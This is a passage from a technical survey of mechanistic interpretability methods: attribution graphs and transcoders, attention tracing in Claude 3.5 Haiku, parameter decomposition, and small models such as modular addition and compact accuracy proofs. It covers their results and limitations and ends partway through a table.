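To match the original model more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected substitute for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token position. They add these differences back as constants, called error terms. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors used in layer normalisation at their values from the original run.

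The corrected substitute reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would give the same match, because the error terms would then contain the whole MLP output.

Freezing also makes the interactions between features linear, which gives a clear meaning to how much one feature contributed to another. An attribution graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

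$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $h_t$ is the target's value before JumpReLU. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route from source to target. If both are at the same position, one route is the direct connection through the residual stream, which is the virtual weight. A route through one attention head contributes $A_{ij}\, e_t^\top W_O W_V\, d_s$, with $A_{ij}$ the frozen attention weight, $d_s$ the direction the source writes and $e_t$ the direction the target reads.

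Suppose a head attends with weight 0.8 from the target's position to the source's, and the rest of that product is 0.5. Then $w_{s \to t}$ is 0.4, and a source with activation 5 contributes 2.0. If another feature contributes −0.5 and an error term contributes 0.3, the target's total is 1.8. If the target's threshold is 1, the total exceeds it and the feature's activation is 1.8.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, by routes of any length, is

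$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if a feature supplies half of a node's input, and that node supplies 40 per cent of the output's input, the feature has an influence of 0.2 by that route. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

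Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off for a prompt that ends in an invented acronym, IASG. Their completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that comes from nodes in the graph instead of error terms or pruned nodes:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

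### How a model completes "DAG"

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The attribution graph for this token has three main paths, one from each word that supplies a letter. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote D as the first letter, features for "Analytics" promote A as the second, and features for "Group" promote G as the third. These lead to features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N.

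This description simplifies the graph considerably. Three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them by hand into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. They tried to automate this grouping, but no method handled every case they needed.

They tested the account in the original model by reversing the sign of all the activations in a supernode. Reversing the features for each word weakened the features for the corresponding letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". With attention frozen, the first step of such a test is almost certain to succeed, because the graph's edges already give the direct effect. The test is informative because it shows whether later features and the output also change as predicted. For each supernode, the researchers chose the range of layers where the intervention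 reduced the answer's score the most, which favours the explanation.

"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and turned on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also connects "Dallas" directly to "Austin", so the two-step route operates alongside a direct one. Arora and colleagues later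 traced the same question through neurons in a different model.

Lindsey and colleagues found a less expected mechanism in rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model end the second line with "habit", while the same kind of intervention at other positions didn't change the last word. The model had therefore selected possible rhymes in advance. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, and the graphs can't show which.

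Ameisen and colleagues could check what individual features do in arithmetic by running all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found one path in Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, but the last digit was now that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

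The full set of additions also exposed wrong labels. The researchers had relied on examples from ordinary text to label one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such errors to be worse in subjects less orderly than arithmetic, where nobody can list all the cases.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They usually spent one or two hours reading a graph, and more time on follow-up experiments.

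### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the 18-layer model's graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, so the graphs are a good guide to which features affect which, though with many exceptions.

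In a second test, the researchers made the same small change to the corrected substitute and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The mismatch grew with each layer, and the effects could differ drastically in size. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the MLP outputs better and their features were more interpretable. Adding features therefore doesn't reliably make the substitute work more like the model.

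### What one graph leaves out

Error terms affect other nodes in a graph, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80 per cent of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance. But researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt, because they can't follow a path past an error term. The problem is worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

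The graphs also omit inactive features, though a feature's inactivity can be important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when someone asks it a question. Features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppress them, so they don't appear in a graph of the correct answer about Jordan. The researchers identified the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

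Each graph describes one prompt, and combining graphs is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The connections between features that hold for every prompt are mostly hard to interpret, partly because of interference weights, and they omit everything that attention moves between positions.

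### Explaining where the heads look

Freezing attention can leave out the most important part of an explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that Haiku answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show why the heads attended to that word, which the account of induction heads in small models did explain.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing information. If the two residual-stream vectors behind an attention score are each a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

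$$\sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\, \big(d_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_n\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

where $a_m$ is the activation of feature $m$ at the attending position, $b_n$ is that of feature $n$ at the other position, and $d_m$ and $d_n$ are the features' directions. The largest terms indicate which pairs drew the head's attention.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. When two features are many layers apart, there are too many possible chains of heads between them to check each one. With 32 heads per layer, there are over 33 million ways to choose one head from each of five layers. To avoid this problem, they replaced the cross-layer transcoder with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. As a result, they lost the linear path through the MLP layers that transcoders provide.

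For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads for this, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

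The method also uncovered an unexpected mechanism in Haiku. When the model is asked a question such as whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. Haiku doesn't seem to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appear to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

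These explanations still apply to one prompt at a time, so they can miss general limits such as the 1986 cutoff that Luger and colleagues found. The technique also does not fully explain the attention weights, since a high score at one position matters only relative to the scores at the others. Kamath and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to "correct answer" features, but error terms hid much of how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

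Other researchers have tried to simplify attention or replace it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to set most of its attention to zero. On ten attribution graphs, explaining 90 per cent of the influence that attention carried took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. The simpler graphs describe the retrained model, not the original GPT-2. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained interpretable substitutes for both attention and MLP layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba.

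In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, set out to replace all the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder. One kind imitates the MLP layers, another imitates what the heads move, and a third, the query-key transcoder, imitates where they look. It learns separate features for queries and keys and rebuilds the score of head $h$ between positions $t$ and $s$ as

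$$\hat{S}_{h,t,s} = \frac{1}{8}\Big(b^Q_h + \sum_i a^Q_{t,i}\, u^Q_{i,h}\Big) \cdot \Big(b^K_h + \sum_j a^K_{s,j}\, u^K_{j,h}\Big)$$

where $a$ stands for feature activations, $u$ for the vector each feature contributes to that head, and $b$ for constants. About 10 to 20 query features and as many key features are active per token. With 15 of each, a single score has 225 feature pairs, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small together have 32,400 for every pair of positions.

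The project covers every layer, but it uses the substitutes to find the features behind a chosen behaviour, so its results are still circuits for particular tasks. Replacing everything also risks a build-up of errors. When Kamath and colleagues tried features built for the attention layers, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the graphs, so they chose autoencoders on the residual stream instead.

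### Whether the substitute works like the model

A transcoder could predict every MLP output correctly and still compute it differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The model computes its answer in several steps, but the transcoder can replace them with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same result. The sparsity penalty encourages this because a single feature that writes the results of two successive steps directly avoids the penalty for a second feature.

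The Copenhagen example may be a real case. The graph from ordinary transcoders contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph showed none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if these features also reinforce each other in the original model, their shorter explanation is unfaithful to it. This risk is one reason to split up the model's own weights instead of training a substitute.

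Researchers can look for such differences by applying the method to a task that has already been explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

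Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and the resulting substitute model had a token accuracy of 59 per cent. The most influential features for the 1711 prompt clearly concerned larger numbers. One was most active just before later dates in historical texts, including a date in Roman numerals. But it promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another promoted numbers above about 39 but contributed nothing for certain starting years. A third promoted years from about 10 to 30, but only when the starting year was between 06 and 14.

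The neurons respond to the starting year across its range, but none of these three features does. The features could still add up to the same behaviour, with different ones active for other years, but then a graph for 1711 would reveal little about which features handle 1780. The replication therefore confirms that the method finds relevant features, but not that it recovers the mechanism researchers already knew.

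Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked which transcoder features correspond to something in the original MLP. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many "neuron features", which read and write nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these made up 6 to 37 per cent of features, depending on model size, but 58 to 83 per cent of feature activations, so transcoders for those layers largely describe the model's individual neurons.

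The other features correspond less closely to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared both times. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, about half of them neuron features. The researchers also compared how the real MLP layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The responses matched well for neuron features and poorly for the rest.

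Ameisen and colleagues found that a model reduced to its most active neurons performed worse than transcoders on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result in Gemma 3 4B, then trained a single linear correction for the output of the remaining neurons. With the correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders, although the transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. Evidently, some of what a transcoder reproduces has little effect on the model's predictions.

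Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature's strongest response in ordinary text was to the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while the figure for neurons in dense models was close to zero. Neuron features are also rare in early layers, where neurons may be more polysemantic. Researchers who want readable units in those layers therefore have more reason to use a transcoder, but they can be less sure that its features match the model's own.

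## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

Parameter decomposition splits each of a model's weight matrices into simpler matrices that add up to the original, instead of training a substitute for the model's layers. The original architecture can therefore run with any selection of these pieces as its weights. The most detailed test is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, which the company Goodfire published in May 2026.

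The pieces are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where piece $c$ reads along the direction $v_c$ and writes along the direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. If $v_c$ is (1, 0, 2) and $u_c$ is (0, 3), the input (4, 7, 1) gives a reading of 6 and an output of (0, 18). A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

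There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, just as 7 is 3 + 4 and also 10 − 3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for a decomposition that meets four aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- The pieces that matter are faithful to the model: they give the right output whichever of the other pieces are on or off.
- Each piece is simple, involving as little computation as possible.

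### Why every combination counts

The third aim is stricter than it may look. Suppose that on some prompt piece A adds 5 to the score of "Paris" and piece B subtracts 5:

| Pieces switched on | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | +5 |
| B only | −5 |

A researcher who switched off A and B together would see no change and might conclude that neither matters. Switching them off separately shows that both do. Partial ablations can also show this, since A at full strength and B at half strength would add 2.5.

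Testing only one combination would also allow a useless solution. For each training text, one could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text, label it the only piece that matters there, and then add one more piece to make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would match the model on every training text without explaining how the model works. It would fail if other pieces were left on, because they would interfere.

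The strict requirement is also what would let separate explanations combine into a map. If the set of pieces $S_1$ explains the model's output on prompt $x_1$, and $S_2$ explains its output on $x_2$, then the two sets together should work on both prompts:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

where $f(x \mid S)$ is the model's output when only the pieces in $S$ are on. Circuits that researchers find one task at a time come with no such guarantee.

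### Three versions of the method

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from early 2025, introduced splitting a network into sparsely used parts that sum to its weights. Each part was as large as the whole model, so the method needed too much memory for large networks. Stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, used rank-one parts instead. It also trained a second network to predict how important each part is at each token position, and checked the predictions with random partial ablations. Researchers applied it mainly to toy models, though one group tried it on a single layer of GPT-2 small.

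Random ablations rarely include the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, after training with random ablations alone, a deliberate search could find combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes such a search in training.

The second network gives piece $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the piece runs at strength

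$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on, and one with importance 0 can take any strength. The total loss has five terms:

$$L = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{few}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

The researchers choose the coefficients $\beta$. The first two terms encourage faithfulness by penalising the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with its pieces at strengths $m_c$. In $L_{\text{random}}$ the values of $r_c$ are random, while in $L_{\text{adversarial}}$ an optimiser picks them to make this divergence as large as it can. The last term, $L_\Delta$, is the average squared entry of $\Delta$, and penalises differences between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

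The other two terms keep the pieces few and simple. For a batch of $N$ token positions, they are

$$L_{\text{few}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c, \qquad L_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{n=1}^{N} |g_{n,c}|^p$$

where $g_{n,c}$ is the importance of piece $c$ at position $n$. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which makes $s_c$ closer to a count of the positions where the piece matters.

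The loss includes the frequency term because even a rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs, as the two poles of a neuron can. Suppose such a piece matters at 500 of 1,000 positions and could be split into two pieces that each matter at 250. $L_{\text{few}}$ is 0.5 either way, so it doesn't favor the split, but splitting lowers $L_{\text{frequency}}$ from 4.48 to 3.99. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula partly by trial and error, and say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece is.

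### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model they trained themselves, with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices of each attention layer and the two matrices of each MLP layer, 24 matrices in total. They left out the embedding and unembedding, which hold more than half of the parameters.

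Training started with 38,912 pieces and ended with about 10,000 in use, fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons even though the pieces also cover attention. On average, 205 matter at each token position. When the researchers started with between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their features, however many they had, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. The number of VPD pieces in use therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings.

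To test whether the pieces are interpretable, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD pieces did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers excluded texts where the piece's importance was below 0.1.

They also measured how well the model predicts text when only some of the pieces run. The last column of the table gives the share of the original training after which the model was equally good:

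| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss of 2.72 was measured with every piece running, so it shows that the pieces together reproduce nearly all of what the 24 matrices do, but not that a short explanation is possible. The bottom two rows are closer to what a person would get from reading only the pieces that matter for each token, and they recover just 8 to 12 per cent of the training compute. The 27 per cent figure is higher because unimportant pieces stay on at half strength on average.

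The GPT-4 autoencoder described earlier scored about as well as the bottom two rows, but it replaced the activations at only one layer, and the two models are too different for a close comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues did not train VPD to do well with only the important pieces. They say that such training would easily produce nearly perfect scores without capturing more of the real computation.

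The adversarial test is less favourable. An optimiser adjusted the strengths of the supposedly unimportant pieces to change the model's predictions as much as possible. It had to use the same settings for 128 texts at once, so it could not exploit the quirks of a single text. The divergence from the original model grew quickly with the number of optimisation steps:

| Steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
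|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives 67.2. So removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces ruins the model's output, and the 205 pieces per token are not a complete list of what the model uses. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations of separate prompts to be combined.

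Bushnaq and colleagues don't want robustness to every possible ablation either. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add a little noise to a score, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise normally cancels, but an optimiser that removed only the negative half would raise the score by 5. Counting all 100 circuits as important would make the explanation much longer to cover a case that almost never arises. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone might realistically perform, but they have no exact threshold.

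### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Most earlier work treats the attention head as the unit of analysis. VPD decomposes the matrices of a whole attention layer, so a piece can extend across all its heads. In layer 1 of the model (counting from zero), none of the query or key pieces lies entirely within one head. Bushnaq and colleagues could then write a head's attention score as a sum over pairs of pieces. Leaving out the adjustment for the distance between tokens, the score in head $h$ between positions $i$ and $j$ is

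$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_{Q,c} \cdot x_i)\,\big(u^h_{Q,c} \cdot u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_j)$$

where $Q$ and $K$ mark query and key pieces. Layer 1 uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs.

One pair of pieces produces most of the attention to recent tokens. Both pieces matter at more than 96 per cent of positions, and they interact most strongly when the tokens are close together. Head 1 is the layer's clearest previous-token head, but several other heads also attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads where it had been strong, while removing any other query piece made almost no difference.

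The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes several heads, including head 1, attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. A label such as "previous-token head" therefore describes only part of what head 1 does, and other heads share that behaviour.

A third behaviour is more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". It operates mainly in heads 3 and 5. The detection is crude, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

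These results don't settle whether attention superposition exists. Bushnaq and colleagues use that term only when a layer performs more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread across, and they have not shown that this happens. They also have only weak evidence about why the model spreads attention to recent tokens across several heads. The heads seem to read from mostly different directions in the residual stream, so together they may move more information than one head could.

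### Predicting "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of pieces matter on even a short prompt, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a smaller set that still predicts this word, again using adversarial ablations. They were left with 150 pieces, in which two pathways contribute most to "her":

1. An MLP piece in layer 0 responds to "princess". Attention in layer 3 carries information about female gender from there to "lost", where an output piece raises the score of "her". Removing this output piece from the full model changes its top prediction to "his".
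2. Pieces in the layer 0 MLP respond to "lost". They activate a piece for verbs in layer 2, which leads to another that favours words such as "her" and "his".

When the researchers repeated the search without adversarial ablations, they got only six pieces, almost exactly the main ones from these two pathways. The six predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's, and they also work for "The lady lost". They are not the whole mechanism, because they can't suppress the pathways that favour other words. When an optimiser controlled the strengths of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the 150-piece version, it fell to 0.443, so that version is also incomplete. The researchers don't try to explain most of its pieces.

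Bushnaq and colleagues argue that much earlier work on circuits probably has the same problem, because it tests a circuit under only one kind of ablation. The indirect-object study is a partial exception, because it also searched for the sets of heads whose removal did the most damage.

A similar search for "The prince lost his" found 160 pieces. Of these, 95 were also among the 150 found for "princess", at the same positions. The six-piece version for "prince" predicts "his" even when the prompt says "princess". The researchers take this as a sign that the model predicts male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

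### Changing what one piece writes

If the account of a piece is right, changing its write direction should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the layer 2 MLP that matters on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and seldom on the same characters elsewhere. They edited it so that the model would complete every emoticon with "o", making a surprised face:

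$$W' = W - \big(u_c + \alpha\, \hat{u}_o\big)\, v_c^\top$$

This replaces the old write direction $u_c$ with $-\alpha\,\hat{u}_o$, where $\hat{u}_o$ is the direction that raises the score of "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of the piece's reading on emoticons.

The edit worked but had some side effects on other predictions. The researchers compared it with LoRA, a standard way of training a small adjustment to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused fewer side effects near emoticons than the manual edit, but more in text as a whole. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The experiment supports the researchers' account of this piece, but it doesn't show that VPD is a better editing tool. They say they picked the task because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons.

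### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders and measured how much the prediction error rose. The error rose less with VPD for the same number of active units, including when they counted units in two other ways. But this comparison favours VPD, which trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's output.

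They therefore trained another set of transcoders on the final predictions. Some received the original model's activations as inputs, and others received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The researchers tested both sets under both conditions. These are the rises in error for ordinary transcoders and for VPD:

| | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
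|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

With matched training, VPD no longer has a general advantage. The best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for but do much worse under the other conditions. A transcoder that accurately imitated its MLP layer would do about equally well under both, so Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained on inputs with errors had learned to compensate for one another's errors.

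Transcoders give more consistent results than VPD. The researchers ran each method several times from different random starting points and matched every unit with its closest counterpart in another run. With ordinary training, the average cosine similarity between matched units was 0.81 for transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders. VPD scored 0.52 on read directions, 0.48 on write directions and 0.28 on whole pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. But if several are equally good, a map would depend partly on the run that produced it.

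### Obstacles to larger models

The network that predicts importance is a major obstacle. It takes in activations from every decomposed matrix and scores all 38,912 pieces at every position. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It is also a black box, so it shows which pieces matter on a prompt but not why. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need larger versions of this network, and perhaps more adversarial steps. Several training settings also need careful tuning for each new model.

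The method would have other limitations even if it scaled easily. The graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular prompt, but they don't give the rule for how pieces combine inside neurons and attention, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. The method for grouping related pieces across matrices considers only pieces that matter at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms such as induction heads, whose parts work at different positions.

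Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, made a later attempt to reach larger models. Their method ties each piece to a feature of the residual stream and switches the piece on only when that feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models and ran their own odd-one-out test, in which guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time:

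| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder adapted to one matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |

VPD was no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Cao and colleagues ran these decompositions themselves, so their choice of settings could partly explain the poor results. However, VPD stayed near chance on the larger models when they ignored its weakest activations.

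Cao and colleagues' method scales partly because it leaves out the loss terms that make the pieces sum to the original weights and those that test ablations. They dropped these after finding that the terms had mixed or harmful effects. There is therefore less reason to regard the pieces as parts of the original matrix. The researchers also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method.

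Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the indirect-object circuit. They found pieces for detecting repeated names, for induction and for steering attention away from the repeated name. When they removed one query piece and one key piece from head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, the head largely stopped attending to the repeated name. Other pieces were less specific than the mechanism seemed to require. For example, one piece in an induction head represents "the token after a name" instead of "the token after John". They only partly understand several other pieces that behave alike.

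## Small models and models trained to be easy to map

Bushnaq and colleagues could not fully explain even a four-layer language model. Researchers have come closest to complete accounts with much smaller networks that do one task, for which they can list every possible input and its correct answer. Other researchers train language models under constraints meant to keep the mechanisms simple.

### Addition on a clock face

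The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. It takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, both below $p$, and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by $p$. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises a version in which $p$ is 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). A clock does the same with $p = 12$. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, and five more hours add 150. The total, 420 degrees, points the same way as 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

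The network uses several such clocks at once, each running at its own frequency $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The network converts $a$ into $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\sin(\omega_k a)$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these using trigonometric identities, such as $\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$.
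3. The output weights use another identity to give each possible answer $c$ a score that depends on $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$ at every frequency.

Each of these cosines equals 1 for the right answer. With $p = 113$ and a single frequency, the highest score for a wrong answer is 0.998. Different wrong answers score close to 1 at different frequencies, so adding the cosines for several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the others.

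Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining weights and activations and by ablating individual frequencies. They also explained "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly, in what looks like a sudden change. The general algorithm had been developing gradually, and training then removed what the network had memorised.

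Even this account doesn't apply to every network that learns the task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which different training settings produced different circuits. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight frequencies, while one-layer MLPs used about half as many as there are numbers (56 for $p = 113$).

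Researchers can also start from a known mechanism. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. If an interpretability method fails to recover the program from those weights, researchers know the method is at fault. They can also swap a compiled part into a trained model to test whether they understand the part it replaces. But compiled models are less realistic than trained ones, and the compiler's developers say they will probably never compile a full language model.

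### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 copies of a tiny transformer, with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The copies were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

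The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. Given 5, 10, 40 and 41, the head puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40.

One can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to check far fewer cases, and must assume the worst about anything it doesn't check:

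| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
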